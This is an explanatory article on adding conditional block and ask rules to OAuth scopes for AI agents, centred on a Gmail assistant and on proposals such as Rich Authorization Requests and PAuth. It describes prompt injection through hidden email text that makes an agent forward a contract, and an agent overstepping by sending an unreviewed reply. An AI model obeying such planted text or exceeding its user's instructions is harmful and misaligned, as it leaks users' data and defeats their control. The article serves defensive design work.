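# Adding conditional block and ask rules to OAuth scopes for AI agents' tool calls

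## What does an OAuth scope permit, and what changes when an AI agent holds the token?

OAuth is an internet standard that lets a person give an application limited access to her account on another service without sharing her password. The application requests one or more scopes, which are named permissions for kinds of action, such as reading mail or sending it, and the person agrees or declines. Web and phone applications have used OAuth for more than a decade. AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, now use it too.

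Scopes give only coarse control over an agent. A user may be happy to let an assistant read and answer her mail, but only mail about one project, and only if she reviews anything addressed to a client before the assistant sends it. Scopes can seldom express such conditions. One remedy is a separate software layer that checks each action the agent attempts against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user first.

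### How an application gets access

Before OAuth, users gave applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and the user could not limit the application's access to part of her data or to a period of time. To cut off one application, she had to change the password, which cut off all the others too.

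OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential and involves four parties. The standard calls the user the resource owner and the application the client. The authorization server checks who the user is, obtains her agreement and issues the credential. The resource server is the service that holds the data, such as Gmail. One company may run both servers, as Google does.

Suppose a mail assistant needs access to a user's Gmail. It sends the user's browser to Google's authorization server with its identifier and the scopes it is requesting. The user signs in there and sees a consent screen that describes the access. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. Hardt recommends that the code expire within ten minutes. The assistant exchanges it for an access token and never receives her password.

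An access token is a string that represents the scopes the user agreed to and how long the access lasts. The application that carries it usually can't interpret it. Access tokens for Google accounts expire after an hour, but an application can also obtain a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. An application can therefore still have access long after the user has forgotten consenting once.

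Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard, defines them as tokens that any party holding one can use without further proof of identity. The application puts the token in the header of every request, after the word "Bearer", and the service checks it each time. The service returns an HTTP 401 error if the token is expired or invalid, and a 403 error with the code "insufficient_scope" if the token is valid but its scopes do not cover the request. A developer quoted Gmail's version of the scope error in a forum post, *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes."*

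The most important scope here is gmail.modify. Google describes it as permission to read, compose and send mail from the user's account, with the sole exception of permanently deleting mail without first moving it to the trash. An application with this scope can open any message in the mailbox and write to anyone, because the scope can't be limited to particular labels or recipients.

### From a sentence to the mailbox

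In OAuth, an AI agent is a client like any other. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, bases its approach to securing agents on the fact that they access outside services the same way web and mobile applications do, so years of OAuth practice carry over. Agents differ from those applications in how their requests come about.

An agent acts through tool calls. A tool is a function that software offers to the model, and a tool call is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, to discover and call tools. An MCP deployment has more parties than the usual user and application. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists a user, a host (the AI application the user talks to), one or more MCP clients inside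 the host, and the servers they connect to. Google's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server as a proxy that stands between the service and the model and translates the service's responses into a form the AI application can use.

The client first sends the server a tools/list request, and the server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the client sends tools/call with the tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these messages, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model decides which to call, and when, from the user's words and its reading of the context. A server may limit the list to the tools that the caller's scopes permit.

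Google runs an MCP server for Gmail, and Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* offers a test question for it: "What did Ariel say in her last email about our marketing plan?" The model has the menu in front of it and picks a tool named search_threads. In outline, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_threads",
    "arguments": { "query": "from:ariel marketing plan" }
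  }
}
```

The MCP client adds the access token to the header and sends the request. The model never needs to see the token. The server acts as OAuth's resource server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires, and confirms that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it specifically for this MCP server. It then searches the user's mailbox and returns a list of threads with their subjects and a snippet of each message. Full messages require a second tool, get_thread, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. The model chooses the thread that looks right and calls get_thread with that thread's identifier. The server returns the text of Ariel's email, and the model writes its summary.

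If someone other than Google runs the MCP server, that server must make its own authenticated request to the Gmail API, the interface through which outside software reaches a mailbox. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how the server should do this. Whoever runs the server, every HTTP request from client to server carries a token. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the session that used to tie requests together, so each request is now independent of the others (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

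The user typed one sentence. The model turned it into two calls, and she chose neither of them.

Agents can now do more with such a connection. An earlier edition of Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools and two scopes. An agent could draft a message but had no tool for sending it. The newer edition lists thirty tools, including send_message, reply and forward, and adds gmail.modify to the scopes for developers to request.

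### What changes with an agent

A conventional application also holds broader permission than it needs. A program that files newsletters into folders may hold gmail.modify, and nothing in the token stops it from writing to the user's boss. It doesn't, because its developer never wrote code that does. Where an application does send mail, it normally does so after the user presses a button marked Send, and South points out that clicks and form entries of this kind are a clear, auditable grant of intent. The breadth of the scope was tolerable because the developer's code was narrow. (A dishonest developer or a stolen token could always spoil this, but those are failures of a different kind.)

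An agent's model composes its calls at run time from the user's request and whatever it has read since, rather than following a fixed list. The same request may lead to different calls tomorrow, and even the developer can't say in advance what they will be.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap in OAuth scopes using operators and operands. The operator is the tool, such as a bank transfer, and the operands are its arguments, such as $100 and Bob. A scope covers only the operator. If a user tells her agent to send Bob $100, the bank can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers, and that permission also covers a $5,000 transfer to a stranger. When Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the tool but changed the amount or the recipient, every call passed a scope check. This result follows from what a scope is, and it means that a service that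 checks only scope cannot detect such changes.

South is more comfortable with OAuth as it stands, and judges that it works well for agents that act while the user is present and within a single system of trust, including consumers who reach their own accounts through AI tools. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because South is mainly concerned with who gets access and on whose behalf, which OAuth handles well, while Sharma and colleagues examine what a single call does once access exists. The second question matters more to a user who worries about which of her emails an assistant opens.

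There are two ways for an agent to make a call that its user would not want. The first is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a user asks for a summary of her unread mail, and one message from a stranger ends with white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The agent reads the text and calls the forward tool. The attacker doesn't need the token, because the agent's client attaches it to the call. Google's guide warns of this danger and advises users not to have their AI application process emails from unverified sources, which is hard to avoid when the application summarizes incoming mail.

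The second is overreach, where the agent goes beyond the task its user gave it and no attacker is involved. For example, a user asks for a draft reply to a supplier, intending to review it first, but the agent writes the reply and sends it. The model may have interpreted the instruction loosely or judged that sending the reply would help, but in either case the supplier has received an email the user didn't review.

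Gmail has no grounds under the scope to refuse to forward the contract or send the reply, because the token is valid and gmail.modify includes sending. An assistant with only gmail.readonly could do neither, so that scope is the sensible choice when a task needs only reading. It doesn't help a user who wants her assistant to send some messages and not others. The AgentDojo benchmark measures the risk from prompt injection by testing agents on everyday tasks with and without it.

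### Two questions about one mailbox

For example, an assistant might hold gmail.modify for a company employee who labels her mail. She wants the assistant to read only mail labelled Projects and never mail labelled Legal. It may write to her colleagues freely but should ask her before sending anything to a person outside the company.

Her wishes cover both which kinds of action the assistant may take and under what conditions a given action may run. The scope determines the kinds of action, here allowing the assistant to read and send but not to delete permanently. A condition is a test on the arguments of the call, the object it touches or the circumstances, such as "the recipient's address is outside the company" or "the thread has the label Legal".

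A rule joins a condition to one of three outcomes. Allow means that the call runs. Ask means that the software holds the call until a person confirms it. Block means that the software refuses the call, whatever the agent's reason for making it; some products write "deny" or "never" for the same thing. If the user sets a rule in advance and it applies to every later call that matches, it is a standing rule. Here is how her wishes compare with her token:

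| What the assistant tries to do | Does gmail.modify permit it? | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Open a thread labelled Projects | Yes | Allow |
| Open a thread labelled Legal | Yes | Block |
| Open a thread with neither label | Yes | Block |
| Send a message to a colleague | Yes | Allow |
| Send a message to an outside address | Yes | Ask |
| Delete a thread permanently, skipping the trash | No | (the scope already rules it out) |

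A cruder form of ask rule is already in use. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. Google's Gmail server can return a form for the user to approve before sensitive actions such as sending, depending on the policies she and her administrator have set. A prompt before every send would cover the fifth row of the table, but it would also interrupt her for the fourth. It would not help with the second and third, where the harm comes from reading mail and no message is sent.

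## Why can a scope not say "only mail with this label"?

Google publishes fourteen scopes for Gmail, and the list is the same for every mailbox. None of them takes a label or a recipient as a parameter, so a user cannot choose a scope that lets her assistant read only mail labelled Projects.

Google could have built finer scopes, as it has for some other kinds of data. But adding more scopes wouldn't give her everything she wants, because of how scopes combine and what they describe.

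### What Gmail's scopes cover

These are the scopes that matter most to a mail assistant, as Google describes them:

| Scope | What an application can do with it | What the user can't limit |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Read all messages and the mailbox settings | Which messages |
| gmail.metadata | See the headers and labels of all messages, but not their text | Which messages |
| gmail.send | Send mail | Who receives it |
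| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Who receives it, and whether a draft waits for her |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send mail | Which messages, and who receives mail |
| gmail.labels | See and edit the labels | Which labels |

The gmail.labels scope covers only the labels themselves. An application that holds it can rename Projects or add a new label, but it can't open the mail filed under either. With gmail.metadata, an assistant could learn that a message carries the label Legal without seeing the text. To read the text of even one Projects message, though, it needs a scope that lets it read all the other messages too.

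Gmail also has no scope that lets an app create drafts but not send them, so a user who wants to review every reply before it goes out can't get that by choosing a smaller scope. Before Google's Gmail MCP server had a sending tool, only the missing tool prevented an agent from sending mail through the server. A token with gmail.compose already allowed sending.

Four of the fourteen scopes contain a condition. They are for add-ons, which are small programs that run in a panel inside Gmail. One of these scopes lets an add-on view messages only while the add-on is running. Google could write that condition into a scope because it means the same thing in every mailbox, unlike a condition about the label Projects. The add-on scopes don't help an outside agent, though. For its MCP server, Google tells developers to request gmail.readonly, gmail.compose and gmail.modify, plus a settings scope if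 the agent will create filters.

### Services that narrow access to particular items

Google Drive's drive.file scope covers only the files that a person uses with a given application. In the process Google describes for desktop and mobile applications, the application sends the user to the consent screen with an extra setting that opens a file picker. She signs in, agrees and selects, say, two spreadsheets. Her browser then returns to the application with a one-time code, the name of the scope and, in a separate field, the identifiers of the two files. The scope's name is drive.file for every user, and Google keeps a separate record of the files she chose.

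Google pushes developers towards the Drive scope that grants access file by file. If a Drive scope opens files "without the user individually granting file-by-file access", Google classes it as restricted, which brings the heaviest review. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers whose applications only handle specific files not to request a broader scope. Developers of mail assistants have no such alternative, because Gmail has no message-by-message grant.

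The drive.file scope covers individual files, and the list of Drive scopes in Google's programming library has none for a folder the user chooses. The picker can let the user select a folder, but Eric Koleda wrote in *drive.file scope* (Wells, 2019), a thread on a Google developer forum, that this does not give access to the files inside it. That answer is seven years old, and Google's current guide explains how to turn on folder selection but doesn't specify what access it grants.

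Microsoft has gone further with files. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which outside software reaches data in Microsoft 365, has a family of "Selected" scopes for SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft explains that permissions in these products don't fit the scopes model exactly, and that there is no scope for writing to one particular list, for example. A Selected scope gives no access until someone with authority over the list assigns the application a role on it, such as read or write. Microsoft stores the application, the item and the role together, and looks for that record when a request arrives. If the application acts for a signed-in user, it can do only what both the user and the application are allowed to do.

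A SharePoint grant can be limited to a folder and covers all the files within it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026). This adds administrative work, because each assignment below the level of a whole site collection stops that item from inheriting permissions, and SharePoint limits how many items can have permissions of their own. Similarly, the person who creates a fine-grained personal access token on GitHub picks the repositories it can reach and sets its permissions separately.

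All three keep a short, fixed list of permissions and store the user's selection somewhere else. Google could build a label picker for Gmail the same way. That would be an improvement, but labels would cause problems that files and repositories don't.

### Why labels are harder than files

The first difficulty is that Google defines its scopes, and a developer declares which ones the application will request, before any particular user is involved. A label such as "Projects" may be created after that, and it exists in one person's mailbox, so a scope named after it would mean nothing to anyone else. A picker solves this because the user makes the selection when she gives consent.

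The set of messages under a label can also change after consent. A file keeps its identifier for as long as it exists, so a grant for that file continues to cover it. Google could limit a label grant to the messages that have the label at the moment of consent, but then the assistant would never see project mail that arrives later, which is most of what she wants help with. Alternatively, access could depend on which labels a message has when the assistant requests it. Anyone who can apply the label could then extend the access. The tools on Google's Gmail server include label_thread and unlabel_thread, so an assistant with those tools could add the Projects label to a thread and then read it. A provider would have to withhold the tools, or at least keep the agent from applying that label. The provider would also have to check labels on every request, which is what a run-time rule does.

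Scopes also cannot express exceptions, because each one can only add permissions. An application that holds two scopes can do everything that either permits. Drive's per-file grants accumulate in the same way. Steven Bazyl explained in Wells's thread that these grants belong to the application rather than to any one token, so each new token covers all the files the user has picked so far.

Suppose that 300 threads carry the label Projects and 12 of them also carry Legal. The user wants the assistant to read only the other 288. A grant for Projects lets the assistant read all 300, and withholding a grant for Legal doesn't protect the 12, because the Projects grant already covers them. Microsoft's folder grants have a similar limit, since none of the four roles an administrator can assign removes access.

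She could work around this by making a third label, "Assistant may read", and applying it only to the 288 threads. A grant for that label would match her wish exactly. But she, or a filter she trusts, would then have to enforce the exception by labelling every new message correctly.

The obstacle to her wish about sending is different, because the recipient is an argument of the call, like the amount in Sharma and colleagues' bank transfers. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives a similar case. A support agent meant to issue small goodwill refunds holds billing:write, the only billing scope available, so it refunds a $10,000 order in full when asked.

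A developer could define a scope named billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd. Auth0 gives this example and advises against it because it would lead to an "explosion of scopes". Auth0 has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells authorization software that stores such limits elsewhere, but the number of scopes does grow quickly. One scope for each whole-dollar limit up to $10,000 makes 10,000 scopes for a single kind of refund. If the limit can also differ for each of 500 customers, the total is five million. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests avoids this by putting the amount and the recipient in a separate structured field.

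### A mailbox with 40 labels

The growth is less dramatic for labels, at least at first. Suppose the user has 40 of them and Google decides to offer a scope for every rule of a given form. The number of scopes depends on the form:

| Form of the rule | Scopes needed |
|---|---|
| Read mail with label X | 40 |
| Read, relabel or trash mail with label X, each as a separate scope | 120 |
| Read mail with label X, unless it also has label Y | 1,560 |
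| Read mail with label X, unless it also has any label from a list of her choice | about 22 trillion |

The first two rows are manageable. Grants are additive, so 40 scopes are enough for any selection of whole labels. A consent screen with 120 boxes would be tiresome, but a picker could hide most of them.

Allowing exceptions increases the number of scopes needed. For "X unless Y", each of the 40 labels can pair with any of the other 39, which gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 scopes. If the exception can be any list of other labels, each label has 2³⁹ possible lists, because each of the other 39 is either on the list or off it. That makes 40 × 2³⁹ scopes, which is too many to publish. A rule with one field for the label and another for the exceptions can express all of these cases.

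The 40 simple scopes would help the user in the running example a good deal. With just the Projects scope, the assistant could read only project mail, including the 12 threads with both labels. It could not read threads with neither label, and she would not have to list them. This would also help against prompt injection, because an attacker who hijacked the assistant could not make it fetch most of her Legal mail. If the assistant also held a scope for sending, the attacker could still have it forward project mail to himself, because per-label read scopes don't restrict recipients.

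### Is there always a smallest scope?

The usual advice to developers is to request the smallest scope that will do the job, which assumes that a smallest scope exists. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checks this assumption against the tables in which Google and Microsoft list which scopes authorise which operations. The Google tables cover 23,852 methods across 517 interfaces, and the Microsoft table covers 919 Graph permissions and 22,305 links between permissions and operations.

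Xu compares scopes by the operations they authorise, without judging which permissions are dangerous. For each scope *s*, *M*(*s*) is the set of all operations it authorises. Scope *s* is at most as large as scope *t* if *t* permits everything *s* permits, that is, if *M*(*s*) ⊆ *M*(*t*). A grant may combine several scopes, and its reach is the union of their sets. A grant is sufficient for a task if its reach includes every operation the task needs, and minimal if no other sufficient grant has a reach that is a strict subset of its own. Xu then lists all the minimal grants for each task. If there is only one, the advice has a definite answer. If there are several, none is the smallest, because any two of them each permit something the other doesn't.

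Gmail's scopes can grant more access than a program needs. For example, a program that only needs to see which labels exist could hold gmail.labels, which also lets it edit them, or gmail.metadata, which also lets it read the headers of every message. The first is riskier for the labels, and the second is riskier for the user's privacy.

On Microsoft Graph, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on the mode of access. The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks, but the other two modes had at least 450 tasks each and were both near 30%. On Google, the figure was 3.2% for tasks built from the operations on one type of resource. Xu connects this lower figure with Google's finer scopes for each service.

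The competing grants can differ widely in what they allow. To list and create permission grants on Graph, an application can hold one permission that reaches 11 operations or another that reaches 355. Microsoft puts both at level 4 on its own published four-level scale of privilege. To read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an application can hold one grant that reaches 286 methods, 144 of which change something, or another that reaches 565, 61 of which change something. A cautious administrator could defend either. When Xu ranked the competing pairs by four measures of risk (operations, changes, services reached and administrative powers), at least two of the measures disagreed on 28.7% of the Google pairs.

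AI models don't reliably choose the narrowest grant. Xu gave six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants and told them to take the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the one that reached the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1%, they took a grant that another option matched or beat on all four measures. In a separate test, where every option was minimal, they found the narrowest 54.6% of the time from the names alone and 79.9% when they could see how many operations each grant covered. Consent screens show users names and short descriptions, but not these counts.

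These rates reflect the catalogues more than the behaviour of agents at work. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, because no public record shows what deployed agents request, and the models picked from a list instead of composing a request. The paper is also a single-author preprint. But the logical point doesn't depend on the rates, because one pair of scopes that overlap without either containing the other is enough to establish it.

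Per-label scopes would produce many pairs in which neither scope contains the other. For example, a scope for Projects and a scope for Clients would both open a thread that has both labels, but each would also open threads the other doesn't. Xu's tables go no finer than methods, where reading a message is one operation whatever its labels, and Xu notes that dividing resources more finely can only add incomparable choices. A longer list of scopes would therefore give the user more control but also more decisions, some with no right answer.

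### What a better catalogue could fix

A provider can always remove one of these ties by adding a scope that covers only the overlap. For between 41% and 67% of the competing pairs, Xu classifies that scope as an ordinary intermediate permission within an existing area, which a vendor might plausibly offer. The remaining pairs would need more unusual permissions, such as one that spans parts of two services.

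Google could close several of Gmail's gaps by adding scopes. It could offer a scope for creating drafts without sending them, which OAuth allows. It could also offer one for sending only within the user's own company, since that condition, like the one in the add-on scopes, has the same wording for everyone. A label picker modelled on drive.file would take more work, because the server would have to look up labels on every request, but the user would still see one scope with a selection beside it.

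A provider can write any one exception, amount or recipient into a scope's name, but users want different ones, and a fixed list of scopes can't cover them all. Users need fields they can fill in, and a check that compares each call with those fields.

No list of scopes, however long, can make an application ask the user before each action, because the application either holds a scope or doesn't. The nearest equivalent is for the application to request a scope only when it needs it, which Google recommends so that users understand why an application wants access. Suppose Google split sending into one scope for colleagues and another for everyone else. The assistant could start with the first and send the user to a consent screen the first time it had a message for a client. If she agreed, it could then write to any outside address without asking her again.

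## Can OAuth itself be extended to carry conditions?

OAuth can carry many conditions that plain scopes leave out, if the service builds support for them. A published extension lets an application request access to one label or one recipient, and health-record systems in the United States attach conditions to ordinary scopes. These methods suit limits that a user can state in advance, such as "only mail labelled Projects". They work less well when the user wants to decide case by case, or when the agent has to calculate a value during the task. PAuth, a research system, handles calculated values by checking each call against the task the user typed, but it requires much larger changes to the services.

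### Structured permissions

The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests adds a parameter named authorization_details. An application can send it instead of a scope or together with one. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines the parameter as a list of JSON objects, each with a type that determines which other fields it may contain. Its main example is a request to pay 123.50 euros to a named merchant.

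A mail provider that wanted to serve the user in the running example could accept this list:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mailbox_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "labels": ["Projects"],
    "except_labels": ["Legal"]
  },
  {
    "type": "mailbox_access",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipient_domains": ["ourcompany.example"]
  }
]
```

The standard defines the fields "type" and "actions", and the other fields are hypothetical. With this grant, the assistant could read the 288 threads labeled Projects but not Legal, and could write only to colleagues.

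Unlike a scope, a single object can include an exception. But permissions from separate objects add together, so another object covering mail labelled Clients would allow access to a thread labelled both Clients and Legal unless it repeated the exception. Keeping an old scope such as gmail.modify alongside the new objects could also allow access that the exception excludes. The standard lets each provider decide how scopes and objects combine, and recommends that a service use only one of the two.

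A developer can't add these fields to a service that doesn't know them. The authorization server must reject an unknown type, and also an unknown field in a known type. Before the request above could work, the provider would have to:

1. define the type and publish its name among those it supports;
2. design a consent screen that explains the labels and the exception;
3. store what the user approved and pass it to the server that holds the mail, either inside the token or in reply to a query about the token;
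4. program the mail server to apply those details to every request.

The consent screen can include the label picker that Gmail lacks. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a similar picker for bank accounts. The application sends a request with empty lists, the customer selects accounts while giving consent, and the authorization server fills the lists with the account numbers.

An application may later request a token with less access than the user approved, so the provider also has to decide whether a request asks for less. The standard has no general way to compare two sets of details, because their meaning depends on the service. For example, permission to write includes permission to read in some services but not in others.

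RFC 9396 gives a service no format for describing its types to a program, so developers of an assistant that connects to many services have to read the documentation and write code for each one. The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to discover this information.

Sharma and colleagues argue that structured requests don't solve the problem for agents. They write that every value must be concrete when the user gives consent, so a task with several calls turns into a series of confirmations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. They note that an agent planning a picnic may not know the price of a park shelter until it has done several other steps.

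The objection is sound for prices and payments that depend on earlier results. It is weaker for standing limits, because a field can describe a whole class of calls. One example in RFC 9396 grants read access to a directory, which covers many reads. The user already knows she wants to keep the assistant out of Legal, even if she can't predict which threads it will try to open.

### A working example in health records

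SMART on FHIR is a set of rules for giving applications access to health records through OAuth. FHIR is the underlying format for the records, and HL7 is the standards body that publishes both. Under HL7's *SMART App Launch*, an application can request a scope such as this one, shortened here because the real version identifies the category by a full web address:

```
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
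```

The scope permits an application to read ("r") and search ("s") only one patient's laboratory observations. Without the part after the question mark, it would cover all of the patient's observations, including blood pressure. HL7 borrowed that part from FHIR servers' existing search syntax, so the condition has the same form as an ordinary query.

HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* lists eight of these scopes that certified record systems in the United States must support, three for categories of medical condition and five for categories of observation. MITRE's *Inferno Tech Talk Aug 14 2024* (2024) announced tests for them in the government's certification test kit. On Health Samurai's Aidbox server, an application whose scope covers only final observations can request all observations, and the server returns only the final ones.

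SMART on FHIR is therefore a working example of conditional scopes, though mainly for reading and for a short list of conditions. ONC, the US office that oversees health software, explains in *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* that the certification rules cover reading records but exclude creating or changing them. Oracle announced support for only the category parameter, and only for Condition and Observation records. HL7 has not yet settled on a set of search parameters that every SMART server must accept.

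The categories are also easier to handle than mail labels because HL7 publishes codes for them that every hospital shares. The same syntax could hold a mail label, but the mail provider would have to get the label from the user.

Overlapping categories cause the same problem as the 12 threads labelled both Projects and Legal. According to HL7, a matching scope grants access to a record regardless of the record's other categories. FHIR's search syntax has a modifier for "not", but HL7 classes modifiers in scopes as experimental because servers may have trouble supporting them consistently. Write permissions are even less precise. An application that only needs to add blood-pressure readings can request permission to create observations, but according to HL7's table, this also lets it add other kinds of observations.

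Long lists of conditions can also make the token too large for some web servers, which limit the header that carries it to 8 kilobytes. HL7 suggests that the token carry a short reference to the scopes instead of their full text.

### Requesting more access during a task

An agent can also start with little access and request more when a call fails. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this step-up authorization. Suppose the mail assistant holds gmail.readonly and its model calls send_message. The server rejects the call with an "insufficient_scope" error and lists the scopes the call needs. The client then sends the user to a consent screen. If she agrees, the client obtains a new token and retries the call.

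This prevents the agent from sending messages during the many tasks that only require reading. But as with any scope requested late, one agreement covers every later message, and the procedure doesn't remove the scope when the task ends.

A user may also not know why a permission request has appeared. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic and on Tuesday receives a request for permission to book parks and write to her calendar. She might want to know which park the assistant chose and what the booking costs, but she can only agree or decline. A hijacked agent could exploit this. If a stranger's email led the assistant to call send_message, the user would see the same consent screen as for a legitimate reply.

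Step-up authorization would be more useful if the request described one action. Zehavi proposes a new error that returns the authorization_details object the application is missing. If the action is sending a message, the object could contain the recipient's address and the text. The authorization server would show these to the user and issue a token that covers only that message.

That would be an ask rule built from OAuth parts. RFC 9396 also allows these details in a type of request that reaches the user on a separate device, such as her phone. The separate device matters because, as Chen and colleagues warn, an agent that controls a browser can press "Approve" itself. Every outside message would need an authorization round trip, and the provider would have to make sure no broader token already permits the call.

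### What the IETF draft requires

Chen and colleagues don't propose a protocol. They work through eleven situations, from smart homes to insurance claims, and list what OAuth would need to support in each. The draft is a work in progress, and its evidence consists of scenarios, with no measurements of deployed agents. Its requirements for a personal assistant translate readily to the mailbox:

| Requirement in the draft | What it would mean for the mail assistant |
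|---|---|
| Authorization context | A request for sending access tells the user which task needs it |
| Task-scoped revocation | She can cancel one task and its access without disturbing the others |
| Pre-authorized constraints | Her limit to Projects stays attached to later calls, so that software can check each one |
| Admission-to-execution binding | If an earlier check let a call through, Gmail can verify the reason and the limits that came with it |
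| Action-specific approval | Her approval of a message covers that recipient and that text, and Gmail verifies it before sending |

Structured requests can record a user's limits, but OAuth has no common method for checking a call the agent makes today against a limit the user approved last week. Each provider has to build that check. The standard revocation procedure also cancels only one token at a time and doesn't track which task a token belongs to.

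The draft also includes conditions that depend on time or on a running total. For example, a home system could be allowed to start the coffee maker only at 7 a.m. on weekdays, and a research assistant could be allowed to download at most 100 papers an hour. Totals are harder to enforce across several agents. If a traveller sets a limit of 100 for a whole trip, a flight agent and a hotel agent can each stay below it but together exceed it. No standard lets services in separate organisations share the count.

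Chen and colleagues suggest "bounded capabilities" to make structured requests less static. A user would approve an outer limit, such as $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles. The agent would then build specific requests as it worked, and the authorization server would check each one against the limit, which amounts to a rules check inside that server.

### Tokens that the application narrows

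An application can also limit its own token before using it. Macaroons, a design from 2014, are bearer tokens with attached conditions such as "amount ≤ $100". A service honours a macaroon only if every condition is true. Anyone holding a macaroon can add conditions but can't remove them. The trusted part of an assistant could therefore narrow a token before passing it to the part that a stranger's email might influence.

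Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, extend the idea to small programs. The application's developer writes a program that inspects requests, then attaches it to an OAuth-like token. The service runs the program each time the application uses the token. The program can consult a log of what the application has done. For example, a mail assistant's developer could write a program that blocks the assistant from sending anything after it has opened a message from a stranger.

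The design relies on developers knowing the minimum access their application needs. That is reasonable for an application that files newsletters, but an agent's developer can't predict which calls the agent will make. The developer could still attach the user's standing limits, because those don't depend on the task. The service would have to agree to run the attached programs, and the user would have to trust the application to attach them.

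### Checking calls against the task

Sharma and colleagues take the limits from the task. Their system, Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), treats the user's instruction as permission for only the calls needed to carry it out. Each service independently works out which calls to expect and asks the user about any call that doesn't match.

Suppose a user types: "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The user signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model on Chase's server translates it into a short program, and ordinary software extracts the part that determines the transfer. The result, which Sharma and colleagues call a natural-language slice, looks like this in outline:

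```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

Chase now has the form of the call but not the amount. The agent requests the balance from Citi, which returns $1,200 in an envelope. An envelope is a data structure that joins a value to the expression that produced it. Citi signs this one. The agent then asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope.

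Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and divides by four. The result, $300, matches the request, so the transfer runs. If a prompt injection makes the agent request $301 or a transfer to someone named John, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer. The agent can't get a larger payment through by inventing a balance of $4,000, because it can't sign as Citi.

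A permission with fixed values could not do this, because nobody knew the amount when the user typed the task. The user also doesn't have to approve the balance lookup or check the division.

### How well PAuth performed

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built by adapting the AgentDojo tasks and adding shopping tasks. It has 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks without asking the user. For all 634 adversarial calls, the service asked the user, which the test counted as blocking but which corresponds to an ask rule here. The test didn't measure how users would answer.

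The perfect score for legitimate tasks also depends on their wording. Sharma and colleagues rewrote vague tasks to specify every value. For example, they replaced "update my rent payment" with a request that gave the payment's subject line and the new amount. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a prompt and 29 required one.

The 634 calls test the matching step more than the translation step. Once the slice is correct, ordinary software checks that each call matches it exactly, so a call with a different amount has to fail. Two of the authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. GPT-4.1 produced the translations in the main runs, and three other models made no errors on smaller sets. The tasks are clear and all the necessary tools are available, and the paper acknowledges that these tasks favour the system.

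Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation would usually cause an unnecessary prompt, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. That is persuasive for random errors, but the agent and the service both use language models to read the same sentence and could misread it in the same way. If the user has two colleagues named Sarah and both models pick the wrong one, the call matches the slice and goes through. PAuth excludes this case by assuming that the task is unambiguous.

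Another weak point is a task that refers to information stored elsewhere, such as "the third email address in my contacts file". A service can't predict that address, so it would ask the user. To avoid the prompt, the agent may look up the address first and write it into the task, with the new words highlighted, for the user to confirm and sign. A hijacked agent could insert the attacker's address instead, so the protection depends on whether the user reads the highlighted text.

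Mail would produce many such cases. PAuth treats text written by a language model as a value no service can predict, so a reply the assistant wrote would trigger a prompt even if it went to a colleague. The user could avoid this only by approving the full text as part of the task. Reading mail is awkward too, because the translated program can't contain loops and has to list every repeated step, but a request to summarize every new thread has no fixed number of steps.

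### What the services would have to do

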